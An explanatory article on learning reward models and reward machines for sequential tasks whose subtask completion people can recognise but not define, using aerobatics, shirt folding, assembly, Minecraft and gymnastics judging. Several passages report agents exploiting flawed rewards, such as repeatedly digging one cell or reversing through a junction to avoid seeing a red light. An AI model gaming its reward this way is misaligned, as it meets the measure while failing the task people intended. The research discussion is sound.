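# Learning reward models for tasks whose subtasks people can recognise as complete but cannot formally define

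## The problem of steps that people can recognise as finished but cannot define

Some tasks consist of steps in a fixed order, and a person watching can tell when each step is finished even though nobody can write down the exact condition. In aerobatics, for example, a pilot flies a roll, levels out and pulls up into a loop, and a judge on the ground can tell that the roll is over and the loop has begun. That moment is hard to define with a formula based on height, speed and bank angle. Level wings alone can't be the test for a finished roll, because the wings are level before the roll starts and pass through level again if the pilot continues into a second one. Requiring a full rotation as well helps, but someone must still decide how far the nose may wander and how long a pause must be to separate two manoeuvres.

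The missing formula becomes a practical problem when the pilot is a computer program that learns by trial and error, because the program needs a score for its attempts. Researchers have tried several ways of getting this score from human judgement instead of a formula, and the methods differ a good deal in how much of the task's structure people must spell out.

### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains programs in this way. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes the environment at that moment (for an aircraft, its position, speed and orientation), and chooses an action, such as moving the controls. The environment then changes to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and a trajectory is the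 recorded sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

Reward is the number given for one time step. Return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Many papers discount the sum. For instance, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The sums below are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

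Standard rewards are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action. A non-Markovian reward also depends on what came before. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that earns reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, or for visiting the rooms of a ward in a given order, neither of which can be judged from the ward's current state alone.

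When nobody can write the reward by hand, engineers can fit a function, called a reward model, to human judgements and use it to supply the reward. The judgements may be demonstrations, choices between two attempts, corrections or labels such as "good" and "bad". Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* that most such work makes the strong assumption that the person judging scores every time step independently and adds up the scores. But people usually watch an attempt from beginning to end, often as a video, and what they saw earlier can affect how they judge a later moment.

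### The use case and its hidden state

Early and colleagues drop that assumption and describe the situations in which they expect it to fail. One of these, which they call "Ambiguous Subtasks", involves an extended task made up of sequential steps, or subtasks (some robotics papers call them stages). It is hard to define formally when a subtask is complete, but reward modelling is still feasible because a human "knows it when they see it". Their example is a gymnastic or aerobatic display that an agent learns from judges' scores, where the start and end of each manoeuvre are hard to define formally. They see it as a possible extension of the single backflip that Christiano and colleagues studied in 2017. They use the display only as a motivating example. Their experiments used simulated tasks and oracle labels, which are judgements computed from a known reward function instead of made by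 a person.

Their formal version adds one ingredient to the ordinary sum of rewards:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory of $T$ time steps, $G(\xi)$ is its return, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, and $R$ is the reward function. The hidden state $h$ is information that affects the reward but is absent from the state the agent observes. The function $\delta$ computes the new hidden state from the old one and the latest state and action. Every trajectory starts from the same fixed hidden state, $h_0$. The reward at time $t$ uses the updated hidden state, $h_{t+1}$, so an action that completes a subtask can earn its reward immediately. Without $h$, the return is the ordinary Markovian sum of rewards.

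For ambiguous subtasks, $h$ holds the subtask status (which subtask is under way, how far along it is and which subtasks are complete). Fitting this kind of reward model requires estimating $R$, $\delta$ and $h_0$ together.

One can treat the hidden state as something in the world that the human can detect but the agent's state leaves out, or as something in the mind of the person judging. Early and colleagues regard the choice as a matter of taste, since the mathematics is the same. For a flying display, the second reading seems more natural, because "the roll is done" is a judgement somebody makes about the aircraft rather than a physical property like its bank angle or speed.

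The equations also prevent $h$ from directly affecting the environment. States and actions feed into $h$, but the next state depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. Early and colleagues describe the hidden state as a second system that "spectates" on events without intervening, much as a scoreboard records play but does not move the ball. An agent with access to $h$ may still act differently because of it, as players may when they look at the scoreboard. The restriction allows this because the influence runs through the agent's actions.

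The restriction separates the problem from partial observability in general, where the agent cannot observe something that changes what happens next. If the state left out how much fuel the aircraft has, for example, an engineer could still learn a lot about the missing variable from flight records alone, because the engine stops when the fuel runs out. No number of flight records will show whether a judge counts a roll as complete, because the aircraft flies on in the same way whatever the verdict. Human judgement is therefore the only evidence from which anyone can learn $\delta$. However, once someone has the right $\delta$ and $h_0$, they can run the update over a recorded trajectory and compute the hidden state exactly, whereas general partial observability usually leaves a probability distribution over the hidden variables.

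With real robots, the same fault may affect both a judge's verdict on a step and what happens later, as when a screw looks tight but isn't and the shelf falls down. Camera-based reward models have a related limitation. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which presents a model that computes robot rewards from images, acknowledges that the model can give two situations the same reward because their images are identical, even when they differ in some unobserved way that matters to the task. It proposes adding a memory or giving the model access to the whole trajectory. It also notes that two cameras usually show the entire scene in its own simulated tasks, so the limitation seldom matters there. But a complete view of the present scene is not enough for a task that depends on order. For example, images of an aircraft in level flight don't show whether it has already rolled.

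### A roll before a loop

A small example lets us calculate how much is lost without a memory of earlier steps. Every aerobatic routine contains one roll and one loop, and each manoeuvre begins and ends in the same state of level flight. The judge gives a routine 1 if the roll comes first and 0 if the loop does. The observed state includes the aircraft's current motion but not the time or any record of earlier manoeuvres. We treat each manoeuvre as a single action to keep the calculation short.

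A Markovian reward model assigns one number to the roll and one to the loop. Both routines contain both manoeuvres, so both get the same total:

$$R(\text{roll})+R(\text{loop})=R(\text{loop})+R(\text{roll})=c$$

If half the routines in the data have each order, the mean squared error of the predicted return $c$ is $\tfrac12(1-c)^2+\tfrac12c^2$. The best prediction for every routine is therefore $c=0.5$, which gives an error of 0.25. A model that used no information about the flying and always predicted the average score would do equally well. More data would not help. If the right order makes up a fraction $p$ of the routines, the best constant prediction is $p$ and the error is $p(1-p)$. This error is smaller the further $p$ is from 0.5, but the model still cannot tell the two orders apart.

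Adding one bit of memory, $h$, removes the error. It starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the aircraft rolls. The reward is 1 for a loop flown while $h=1$ and 0 otherwise.

| Routine | First manoeuvre | Second manoeuvre | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, then loop | $h$ becomes 1, reward 0 | $h$ stays 1, reward 1 | 1 |
| Loop, then roll | $h$ stays 0, reward 0 | $h$ becomes 1, reward 0 | 0 |

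Discounting allows a reward without memory to give the two routines different returns, because a manoeuvre counts for less when it comes second. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of about 5.26 for a roll and −4.74 for a loop gives a return of 1 for a roll followed by a loop and 0 for the reverse. But this fit is an accident of the data, and an agent that optimised this reward could earn about 14.3 by performing three rolls in a row and no loop.

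Adding a bit to the state is an old technique. Thiébaux and colleagues describe it for a reward that an agent should receive only the first time it reaches a goal. The bit records whether the goal has already been true, which makes the reward Markovian again. It does not change the actions or the probabilities of their effects, which is another form of the spectator condition. The agent needs the bit as much as the reward model does, because in level flight an agent without it cannot tell whether a roll or a loop should come next. Reward machines extend the idea from one bit to a finite-state machine that tracks which events have occurred and gives reward accordingly.

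The example avoids the hard part by treating "roll" as a named action. A real agent makes many small control movements, and $\delta$ has to determine from the sequence of states when the roll became complete. Storing a bit to record this is trivial, but deciding when to set it requires the definition that nobody can write. *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from descriptions in ordinary language and connects them to images, describes the other half of the difficulty: "the significance of an observation depends on what preceded it".

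### What Markovian rewards cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that the limitation shown by the roll and the loop is a general one. They considered three ways for a designer to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, there are tasks in some environments that no Markovian reward function can express. The theorem concerns finite environments and deterministic policies, and many tasks can still be expressed with a Markovian reward.

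Abel and colleagues' best-known example, from their DeepMind post of December 2021, is a robot on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The only acceptable policies are to go all the way round the obstacle clockwise or to go all the way round it anticlockwise. The state is the robot's position. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make the clockwise and anticlockwise steps equally good in every cell along the way. But then a robot that steps clockwise from one cell and anticlockwise from the next, moving back and forth for ever, does just as well as one that completes the circuit. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and the state does not include that.

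The proof uses an even smaller example, which can be restated in terms of flying. The state records whether the aircraft is in the first or second slot of its routine, and the task is to fly one roll and one loop in either order. Roll–loop and loop–roll are therefore good, while roll–roll and loop–loop are bad. The returns of the two good routines have the same sum as those of the two bad ones, because each pair contains a roll and a loop in the first slot and a roll and a loop in the second. The good routines therefore cannot both score higher than both bad ones. Discounting does not help this time, because it shrinks the second slot's reward by the same factor in all four routines, and knowing the time does not help either.

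Abel and colleagues tested how often no suitable reward exists by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. This shows that inexpressible tasks are not confined to hand-made examples, but random draws are a poor guide to how common such tasks are among those people care about.

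Skalse and Abate add that if a task is defined only by one desired policy, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, then some Markovian reward makes it optimal. This guarantee is of limited use for ordered subtasks. For example, it does not cover "roll first, then loop", because an aircraft whose policy depends only on the current state will do the same thing every time it is in level flight.

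Abel and colleagues also supply an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable Markovian reward or reports that none exists. In the paper's extended abstract, they suggest using it to detect when the chosen state description is too poor for the task. The procedure is of little use for ambiguous subtasks, because the designer must list the acceptable policies or rank the alternatives in advance, and a judge who can only recognise a finished roll has no such list or ranking.

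Abel and colleagues doubt that a reward that depends on the entire history is a reasonable target for learning, since the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. The hidden state of Early and colleagues is a compromise between remembering the entire history and having no memory. $\delta$ compresses everything that has happened into a summary, which is a single bit for the roll and the loop. This greatly reduces how much must be learned if the summary keeps the right distinctions, and in these tasks only human judgement can indicate which distinctions those are.

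## Tasks of this kind, and why their completion conditions resist definition

Some completion conditions are easy to write. In one of Early and colleagues' simulations, a lander has finished its first subtask once it has spent 50 time steps on the landing pad with both legs on the ground. The simulator reports the lander's position and whether each leg is touching the ground, so a few lines of code can count those steps. An engineer can usually write a condition that sounds just as exact for a folded shirt or a tightened screw, but when it is tried on real shirts and screws, it gives a different answer from a person watching in some cases.

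### Gymnastic and aerobatic routines

A gymnast's floor routine might include a tumbling run with two saltos (somersaults in the air). To a spectator, a salto is over when the gymnast lands and has the landing under control. An engineer could define this as both feet on the floor and the body almost still for half a second. That condition works for the second salto but fails for the first, because the gymnast rebounds straight into the second and is never still. The engineer can't treat the rebound as a mistake, because good gymnasts do it on purpose. The *Exercise Recording Sheets* in the women's rulebook for 2025–2028 list bonuses for acrobatic elements performed in direct connection.

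Dropping the half second of stillness creates another problem, because a gymnast whose feet touch the floor just before she falls on her back would then have completed the salto. Perhaps that should count, but someone has to decide whether it does.

In aerobatics, a pilot can fly several loops in a row with no level flight between them. Counting a loop each time the nose has turned through 360 degrees gives the right number, but credits an egg-shaped loop as much as a round one. Observers care about such differences, and engineers are not very good at putting them into formulas. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* that hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time.

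### Folding a T-shirt

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a reward model on videos that people have divided into steps, splits T-shirt folding into four subtasks: the robot picks a crumpled shirt out of a box, flattens it, folds it and puts it neatly in the corner of the table. Flattening is the difficult one to define formally, although a person can see at a glance when a shirt is flat enough to fold. The obvious formal test would use a camera above the table to measure the area the shirt covers, and count the shirt as flat when that area is at least 95% of what it would be if the shirt were perfectly spread out.

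Suppose a perfectly spread shirt covers 4,000 square centimetres. On one attempt a sleeve has flopped inwards, hiding 250 square centimetres and leaving 93.75% of the full area visible. The test rejects this shirt, although the robot is about to fold the sleeves inwards anyway. On another attempt both sleeves are out, but a pleat one centimetre wide runs down the shirt's 70-centimetre length. A pleat is three layers of cloth with only the top one showing, so it hides 140 square centimetres and leaves 96.5% visible. The test accepts this shirt, and the pleat ends up in the finished fold. No threshold can accept the shirt with the harmless sleeve and reject the one with the pleat, because the pleated shirt has more of its area visible.

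The engineer can add a wrinkle detector, but must then decide how deep a wrinkle may be and where on the shirt it matters. The shirt is flat enough if the next step, folding it, will work. Chen and colleagues similarly explain that starting from a crumpled shirt is hard because a robot that misjudges the flattening compromises the fold. Whether the fold works also depends on the fabric and on how well the robot folds, and nobody can be sure until the robot has tried.

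Labelling progress by elapsed time doesn't avoid the problem, because some shirts take many more movements to flatten than others. Chen and colleagues report that when the label is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, a fully flattened shirt can receive any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

The test for successful shirt folding mixes exact and inexact conditions. A trial that begins with a crumpled shirt succeeds if the shirt is "neatly folded" and in the corner within five minutes. A timer can check the time limit and a camera can check the shirt's position, but judging "neatly" still requires a person or a further definition.

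### Assembling a model from parts

Assembly looks more promising, since parts either fit together or don't. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which estimates a robot's progress through a list of described subtasks, uses toy models that take up to 18 subtasks to build. For the model aeroplane, the robot has to place a wing, insert a screw and tighten it with a drill, among other steps.

A person checks the last of these by looking at the screw and perhaps wiggling the wing. A formal condition might require the screw head to sit within half a millimetre of the surface, but a screw that has stripped its hole can sit at the right height and hold nothing. The engineer can add a minimum torque, the turning force with which the screw must resist the drill. Torque alone would accept a screw jammed halfway in at an angle, but the height condition rejects it, so the two together work fairly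 well. A factory that makes the same joint thousands of times can justify tuning both figures. A robot that has only cameras cannot apply the definition because it cannot measure torque.

Keeping track of the steps is a separate difficulty. As Cao and colleagues point out, dropping the screw should cancel the progress on inserting it but leave the credit for the wing. Reaching for the drill should earn nothing until the screw is in, when it becomes the right next step. Their scoring assumes that earlier subtasks stay complete when the current one fails, which suits a dropped screw but would be wrong if the robot knocked the wing off while picking the screw up.

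The list of subtasks is also partly a matter of choice. In Cao and colleagues' system, the user supplies the steps, the preferred order and how finely to divide the work. One user may treat inserting and tightening the screw as two subtasks, and another may treat them as one. If the screw is in its hole but still loose, the first user would count a subtask as complete and the second would not, even if they agreed about every physical fact.

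### Instructions at home

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the everyday example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you", a request with no known reward function. The helper has to find the cup, pick it up, carry it over and put it down. The first three steps are fairly easy to check. For the last, an engineer might require the cup to be upright, out of the helper's hand and within 50 centimetres of the person.

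A cup on the floor behind the person's chair meets this condition, but a cup 80 centimetres away across a coffee table does not, even though the person can easily reach it. "Within reach" would be a better condition than a distance, and is probably what the speaker had in mind. But a cup of hot tea balanced on the arm of the chair would still meet it, as would a cup placed on the side where the person's arm is in plaster. Each revision brings the condition closer to what the speaker wanted, but somebody must first think of a case that the condition gets wrong.

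People also leave out steps they consider unavoidable. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2026) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, which they want to see. Some of the roads are under construction, so the agent sends them by metro, and they reach the museum but miss the river crossing and the centre.

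Tulli and colleagues define a bottleneck as a state that every possible path to the goal passes through. The river and the city centre are bottlenecks on the tourist's mental map, so mentioning them would seem pointless, but they are not bottlenecks on the agent's map. The method collects states that might be bottlenecks for the user and asks about them in as few questions as possible. It assumes that users can recognise a subgoal they want when asked about it, which resembles the assumption behind ambiguous subtasks. However, "passes through the city centre" is easy to check once the tourist has mentioned it, whereas a person who says that the cup should be near them has not yet given anyone a condition to check.

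### Building in Minecraft

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2021 competition that Shah, Wild and colleagues set in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and keep animals in a world made of blocks. The four tasks were finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, building an animal pen in a village, and building a house in the village's style. Shah, Wild and colleagues chose these tasks because a reward for them would be hard to write. Entrants received an English description of each task but no reward function. Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one.

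A formal condition can capture much of the pen task, which calls for a gate and at least two animals of the same kind inside. A program can start from a pig's square, search outward through every square the pig could walk to, and check that none lies beyond the fence. Then it can count the animals and look for the gate. This is a good test until an agent uses the wall of a house as one side of the pen. Most people would accept that pen, but a test that recognises only fences rejects it. If the engineer allows any solid block as a barrier, the test also accepts a natural hollow in a hillside that happens to contain two pigs, provided the agent puts a gate across the opening.

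The house is harder to define. Its subtasks include choosing a site, putting up walls, adding a roof and leaving a way in. Suppose a house matches the village if at least 80% of its blocks are of types found in the neighbouring houses. A solid cube of the right planks would pass. Requiring an empty space inside, a roof and a door rules out the cube, but a windowless box still passes, and so does a decent house built in the middle of the village's only path.

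Minecraft is a useful case because the game stores the type and position of every block. The agents in BASALT saw only the screen, but an engineer writing a detector could in principle look up everything in the game world. Poor sensors therefore can't explain why "in the style of the village" is so hard to check. The organisers of the 2021 competition also didn't need a rule for when an attempt was over, because the agent ended its own attempt by throwing a snowball. The judges then assessed the result.

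### Office work on a computer

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads what is on a computer and chooses the next click, command or message. Suppose an office manager asks one to find three suppliers of desk chairs, put their prices in a spreadsheet and draft an email recommending one supplier. A script can check that the spreadsheet has three rows, each with a name and a number, and that there is a draft addressed to the right person.

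An agent could pass this test with one price that includes delivery, one that leaves it out and one for a pack of four chairs. The manager would see straight away that the prices can't be compared. The engineer could require every price to be for one chair, with tax and delivery included. That rule is sensible for chairs, but it would be of little use the next day, when the manager asks for help hiring a caterer. Writing careful conditions may well be worth the effort for a task that an agent repeats ten thousand times, but an assistant that takes a different request every few minutes would need new conditions just as often.

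Completion is often easier to check on a computer than in a kitchen or workshop, because computers keep exact records of many events. Software can check whether an email has been sent, a file exists or a payment has cleared, without human judgement. The conditions that are hard to define mostly concern content, such as whether the recommendation follows from the prices.

Finished work can also become wrong without being edited. If the agent writes the email, then notices a mistake in the spreadsheet and corrects the cheapest price, the email may now recommend the wrong supplier. A detector that marked the draft complete when the agent saved it would still show it as complete.

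### What makes the conditions hard to write

These examples fail for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

| Difficulty | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Vague words | "Near", "flat enough", "neatly" | A threshold, which someone must choose and defend |
| Facts the sensors do not show | A screw that looks tight | A torque sensor |
| Many acceptable ways to finish | A pen built against a house | A longer list of acceptable results |
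| Dependence on order | Reaching for the drill too early | A memory of earlier steps |
| Completion that can be undone | A dropped screw, an outdated email | Checking earlier steps again |
| Quality as well as completion | An egg-shaped loop | A graded score |
| Hand-written detectors that break | A stillness test that misses a rebound | Repairs after each failure |

A robot may be unable to tell whether a screw is tight because it lacks the right sensor. This is an engineering problem with a known kind of solution, since a tight screw can be defined. Checking the order of events is a similar problem when each event is easy to detect, because a program can record which ones have happened.

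There are more possible records of what is complete when subtasks can come undone. If the nine subtasks of the model aeroplane always finish in order and stay finished, there are ten possible records, from none complete to all nine. If any subtask can come undone independently of the others, there are $2^9=512$. For a model with 18 subtasks, the figures are 19 and 262,144. Physics rules out many of these combinations, since a wing can't be screwed on if it is missing. A computer can easily store 18 yes-or-no answers, but collecting enough examples of steps coming undone is harder, because people who demonstrate a task usually try to avoid that.

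A task that can be done in many ways may still have a completion condition that is easy to define. Chen and colleagues also studied a robot that unloads dishes from a rack, where passing a dish from one arm to the other is optional. With six dishes, taken one at a time in any order and each passed across or not, there are $6!\times 2^6=46{,}080$ possible sequences. They all leave the same dishes on the table, so a test of completion can check the table alone. A short definition fails when the results themselves vary, as with the village house. Even for the dishes, a program that has to report which subtask is under way must allow for a handover that may never happen.

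An engineer can always handle a vague word by picking a threshold and accepting some mistakes. This is reasonable for many tasks, and a person's own standard may vary too. But changing the threshold can't fix the area test for the shirt, because the test measures the wrong thing. When people judge a shirt "flat enough", they consider the wrinkles, sleeves, fabric and next fold together, and they usually can't say how much weight each one gets.

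Quality also makes completion harder to define, because it can affect whether a subtask is complete as well as how it scores. A slightly crooked fold still counts as a fold, but if it is so crooked that the cloth is in a heap, the robot should start again. A label that records only "complete" or "not complete" doesn't distinguish the slightly crooked fold from a perfect one, while a label that records only quality doesn't show when the robot may move on.

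Detectors are brittle mostly because of the other difficulties. The Interactive Agents Team call their own hard-coded checks for task completion brittle and say the checks took significant effort to create. A rule that seems good enough for a single step may also be inadequate for a long task, because small error rates add up. If each subtask's detector is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right for the aeroplane is $0.95^9$, or about 63%. With 18 subtasks it falls to about 40%, and raising it to 95% would require each detector to be right about 99.7% of the time. This arithmetic applies equally to learned detectors and to people, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer human judgement to a written rule.

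### How far gymnastics has got with written rules

Early and colleagues use gymnastics as an example, though the sport has had a written Code of Points since 1949 that specifies much of what a routine must contain. The Code assigns difficulty values to named elements and sets deductions for faults. One group of judges calculates the difficulty score (D-score), and another calculates the execution score.

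The sport's governing body has worked with Fujitsu since 2017 on a computer system to help judges. According to World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)*, the system recognises elements, measures body positions and angles, and lets judges view a performance from any side. Officials first used it at the 2019 world championships, on the rings, the pommel horse and the men's and women's vaults. By the 2023 championships it covered all ten apparatus.

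According to World Gymnastics' *AI Description*, the system first uses a neural network to find the coordinates of the gymnast's joints in the camera images. Hand-programmed rules based on the Code then break the movement into basic motions and recognise an element as a particular combination of them. These rules need some way of separating the motions of one element from those of the next. Engineers have thus formalised where a gymnastic manoeuvre begins and ends well enough for officials to use the results at world championships, which is good evidence against a strong reading of Early and colleagues' example, on which nobody could do this.

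Judges still make the official decisions. According to World Gymnastics' *Element Recognition Criteria*, officials at the championships use the system for blocked scores, which they hold back for checking, and inquiries, which are formal challenges to a score. The federation considers the system's angles and distances more accurate than the human eye, and accepts that no judge can match it on close calls. It adds that other "execution factors" can determine whether an element counts towards difficulty, so identifying an element can require more than measuring angles and distances.

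Officials have been expanding the system's role. In 2025 the men's technical committee of the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG), now called World Gymnastics, announced plans to use it more to support the difficulty judges at that year's championships in Jakarta. The committee also planned to run a final test of a real-time version there before using that version in competitions in 2026. Supervisors tried the system on two apparatus in Jakarta, and World Gymnastics plans to give it to supervisors on all ten at the 2026 championships in Rotterdam.

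Under the written rules, judges have the most discretion when scoring execution. The *Exercise Recording Sheets* list deductions of 0.1 or 0.2 for poor posture of the head, shoulders and trunk, 0.1 for insufficient amplitude of movement and 0.1 for insufficient involvement of the body parts. The deductions are exact, but "poor" and "insufficient" are vague in the same way as "near" and "neatly". Joint coordinates could help with some of this, since a computer can measure how far an arm travels. Someone would still have to decide how far is enough, and whether that threshold should be the same for every movement and piece of music.

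Officials can make that decision in gymnastics because they have the authority to define what counts. If a technical committee rules that an element requires a certain angle, that angle becomes correct, and gymnasts train to reach it. The committee can also change the sport to make judging easier. In its letter, the FIG reports mainly positive feedback on the current Code, especially on the cut from ten elements to eight, and promises to keep looking for ways to simplify judging. An engineer who defines "near" as 50 centimetres has no such authority, and if the person in the chair can't reach the cup, the definition is wrong. A commercial laundry could write its own code for folding shirts and train its staff to follow it, but a robot in someone's home has to fold them the way the owner likes.

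## Writing the order of subtasks formally and learning the rest

A person may be unable to define when a shirt is flat enough to fold, but can easily say that flattening comes before folding. In many of the other tasks, too, people know the order of the steps but can't define when each one is complete. It seems wasteful to make a program learn both from human judgement, since an engineer could write down the order in a few minutes and let the program learn only the completion conditions.

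A written order is also easy to inspect. An engineer can read the steps for the model aeroplane and confirm that a robot earns no reward for tightening a screw it hasn't inserted, which would be much harder to do from the weights of a neural network. Structure can also speed up training, because an agent that knows which step it is on can learn what to do in each step separately. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car to cross a residential area while obeying right-of-way rules. Their method worked out a formal model of the task's structure during training, and the car used it to learn an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps. Cars trained with two methods that lacked such a model still earned almost no reward after as many as two million steps.

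### Reward machines and labelling functions

The formal model in that experiment was a reward machine. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward machine as having a finite set of states, including one where it starts and some where the task ends. Some papers call these states nodes, which avoids confusion with the states of the environment. The definition also includes a vocabulary of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given time step, such as "a roll has just ended". A transition function, $\delta_u$, takes the current node and the set of true propositions and returns the next node. A reward function, $\delta_r$, takes the same inputs and returns a number.

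The labelling function, $L$, translates the flying into propositions that the machine can use. It takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the set of propositions that are true of that transition.

A machine for the routine in which a roll must come before a loop needs only four nodes:

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the roll | A roll ends | Waiting for the loop | 0 |
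| Waiting for the roll | A loop ends | Failed | 0 |
| Waiting for the loop | A loop ends | Finished | 1 |
| Any | Anything else | No change | 0 |

Suppose a pilot completes the roll at time step 150 and the loop at time step 380. The labelling function returns an empty set at every other step, so the machine stays in the same state. At step 150 it moves to "waiting for the loop" and gives a reward of 0, and at step 380 it moves to "finished" and gives a reward of 1. If the loop comes first, the machine moves to "failed" and the return is 0.

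Under this table, the machine rewards the first loop after a roll and then stops. If it kept only a single bit recording whether the aircraft had rolled, it would reward every later loop, and a pilot could earn 2 by flying a roll and two loops. The machine ignores a second roll before the loop, but a stricter judge could fail that routine by adding one line to the table.

In terms of Early and colleagues' hidden state, the machine has split the update function into two parts:

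$$h_{t+1}=\delta_u\big(h_t,\;L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big)$$

The table specifies $\delta_u$ completely, but the labelling function $L$ must still indicate the time step at which the roll ended, so the undefined completion condition is now part of $L$.

The roll poses a further difficulty, because $L$ takes only one transition as input and level flight looks the same before and after a roll. The engineer could break the roll into smaller events, such as "upside down" and "upright again", and have the machine track those. However, a loop produces the same two events, because the aircraft is upside down at the top. A rule that the nose must stay near the horizon would separate the manoeuvres, but "near" would need a threshold.

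### When the labels are uncertain

An engineer who can't write $L$ can still train a detector that approximates it. Li and colleagues studied agents that have the correct reward machine but only an imperfect detector, which may be a sensor, a trained classifier or a general-purpose model. Unlike $L$, their detectors can use everything the agent has observed so far, which would help with the roll.

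The running example is a robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. Four cells of its grid contain gold, and the robot puts the chance of gold in each at 80%. Two others contain iron pyrite, which is worthless, but the robot can't reliably tell pyrite from gold and puts the chance of gold at 60% in one cell and 30% in the other.

The simplest method, which Li and colleagues call Naive, accepts the more likely label at each step and updates the machine as if that label were certain. At the nearer pyrite cell, gold is the more likely label at 60%, so the machine moves to "has gold" when the robot digs there. The robot then goes straight to the depot and earns nothing. Every later update also starts from the wrong node.

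Keeping a probability for each node seems an obvious improvement. Li and colleagues call one version Independent Belief Updating. After each dig, it adds the chance that this dig produced the first gold. If $p_k$ is the estimated probability that the robot has gold after $k$ digs at the 30% cell, then

$$p_k=p_{k-1}+0.3\,(1-p_{k-1})=1-0.7^k$$

The estimate is 30% after one dig, 51% after two and about 97% after ten. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so digging there again provides no new evidence. The formula treats ten repetitions of one guess as ten independent guesses, and the trained robot learned to dig repeatedly in the same place.

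The same thing could easily happen with a shirt. If a detector gives a crumpled shirt a 10% chance of being flat enough in each of 20 nearly identical images, treating the images as independent raises the chance that flattening is complete to $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, although the shirt hasn't moved.

Li and colleagues' third method, Temporal Dependency Modelling, estimates the machine's current node directly from the whole history. In most of their experiments, they used a recurrent neural network (one with a memory of earlier inputs) trained on recordings labelled with the true node. The method can learn not to treat repeated readings of the same cell as separate evidence.

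They tested the methods in the gold mine and three other simulated environments. In all four, Temporal Dependency Modelling did about as well as an agent with access to the true labels. Agents that had a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any. This is good evidence that a known structure helps even when the labels are unreliable.

The other two methods did well in some environments and badly in others. In one, a car with only a forward-facing camera had to fetch a package without running a red light. The Naive agent learned to reverse through the junction without seeing the light. The light was red less than half the time, so the most likely label was always "no violation". The agent with independent updating waited for green. The Naive agent did better in a kitchen with three chores, each with a one-in-three chance of already being done. It went in and cleaned, while the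 agent with independent updating stayed outside until its estimated probability that the chores were done had risen close to 100%.

These experiments rely on a lot of supervision. Outside the gold mine, the detectors learned from 2,000 labelled episodes in each environment, and the agents also received the true reward throughout training. A simulator supplies both automatically. For an ambiguous subtask, a person could do the tedious work of marking completions in 2,000 recordings, but could hardly judge every attempt over millions of training steps. Li and colleagues suggest relaxing the need for true rewards in future work. They also warn that there may be too few examples of rare transitions to train an accurate model of the machine's node.

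### Learning the order as well

Sometimes people can't write down the order either. In Xu and colleagues' driving task, a car on a priority road must not stop at junctions, while a car on an ordinary road must stop for exactly one time unit, so the machine has to keep track of which kind of road the car is on and whether it has already stopped. Drivers follow such rules without listing them as nodes and transitions.

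Xu and colleagues' method starts with a guess at the machine and uses it to train the agent. If the rewards in an attempt differ from the machine's predictions, the method adds that attempt to a set of counterexamples and looks for the smallest machine that explains the whole set. The method assumes access to the true labels and the observed rewards. Finding the smallest machine is computationally hard, so large problems usually require approximate methods.

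Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, extend this approach to noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, is given the list of propositions, a detector's probability for each one, and a reliable verdict on whether an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded. They suggest that a human supervisor could supply the verdict. The method generates several plausible versions of each noisy record, then looks for a simple machine that explains as many of them as possible, giving less weight to the doubtful ones.

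One of their examples shows why even a good detector may leave much uncertainty. Two of the 108 cells in a simulated office contain a coffee machine. The detector fires in 99% of visits to those cells and 1% of visits to the others. If all cells are equally likely, the chance that the robot has found coffee when the detector fires is

$$\frac{0.99\times 2}{0.99\times 2+0.01\times 106}\approx 65\%$$

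Completions are similarly rare, since a roll ends at only one of several hundred time steps. Even a detector with a small error rate can therefore produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Prob-IRM generally performed about as well as a correct machine written by hand, although it took longer to train. Its main weakness was long tasks. When detections were right 80% of the time, it learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. Error-free records of successful attempts become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. Learning the model aeroplane's nine subtasks would presumably require much better detectors.

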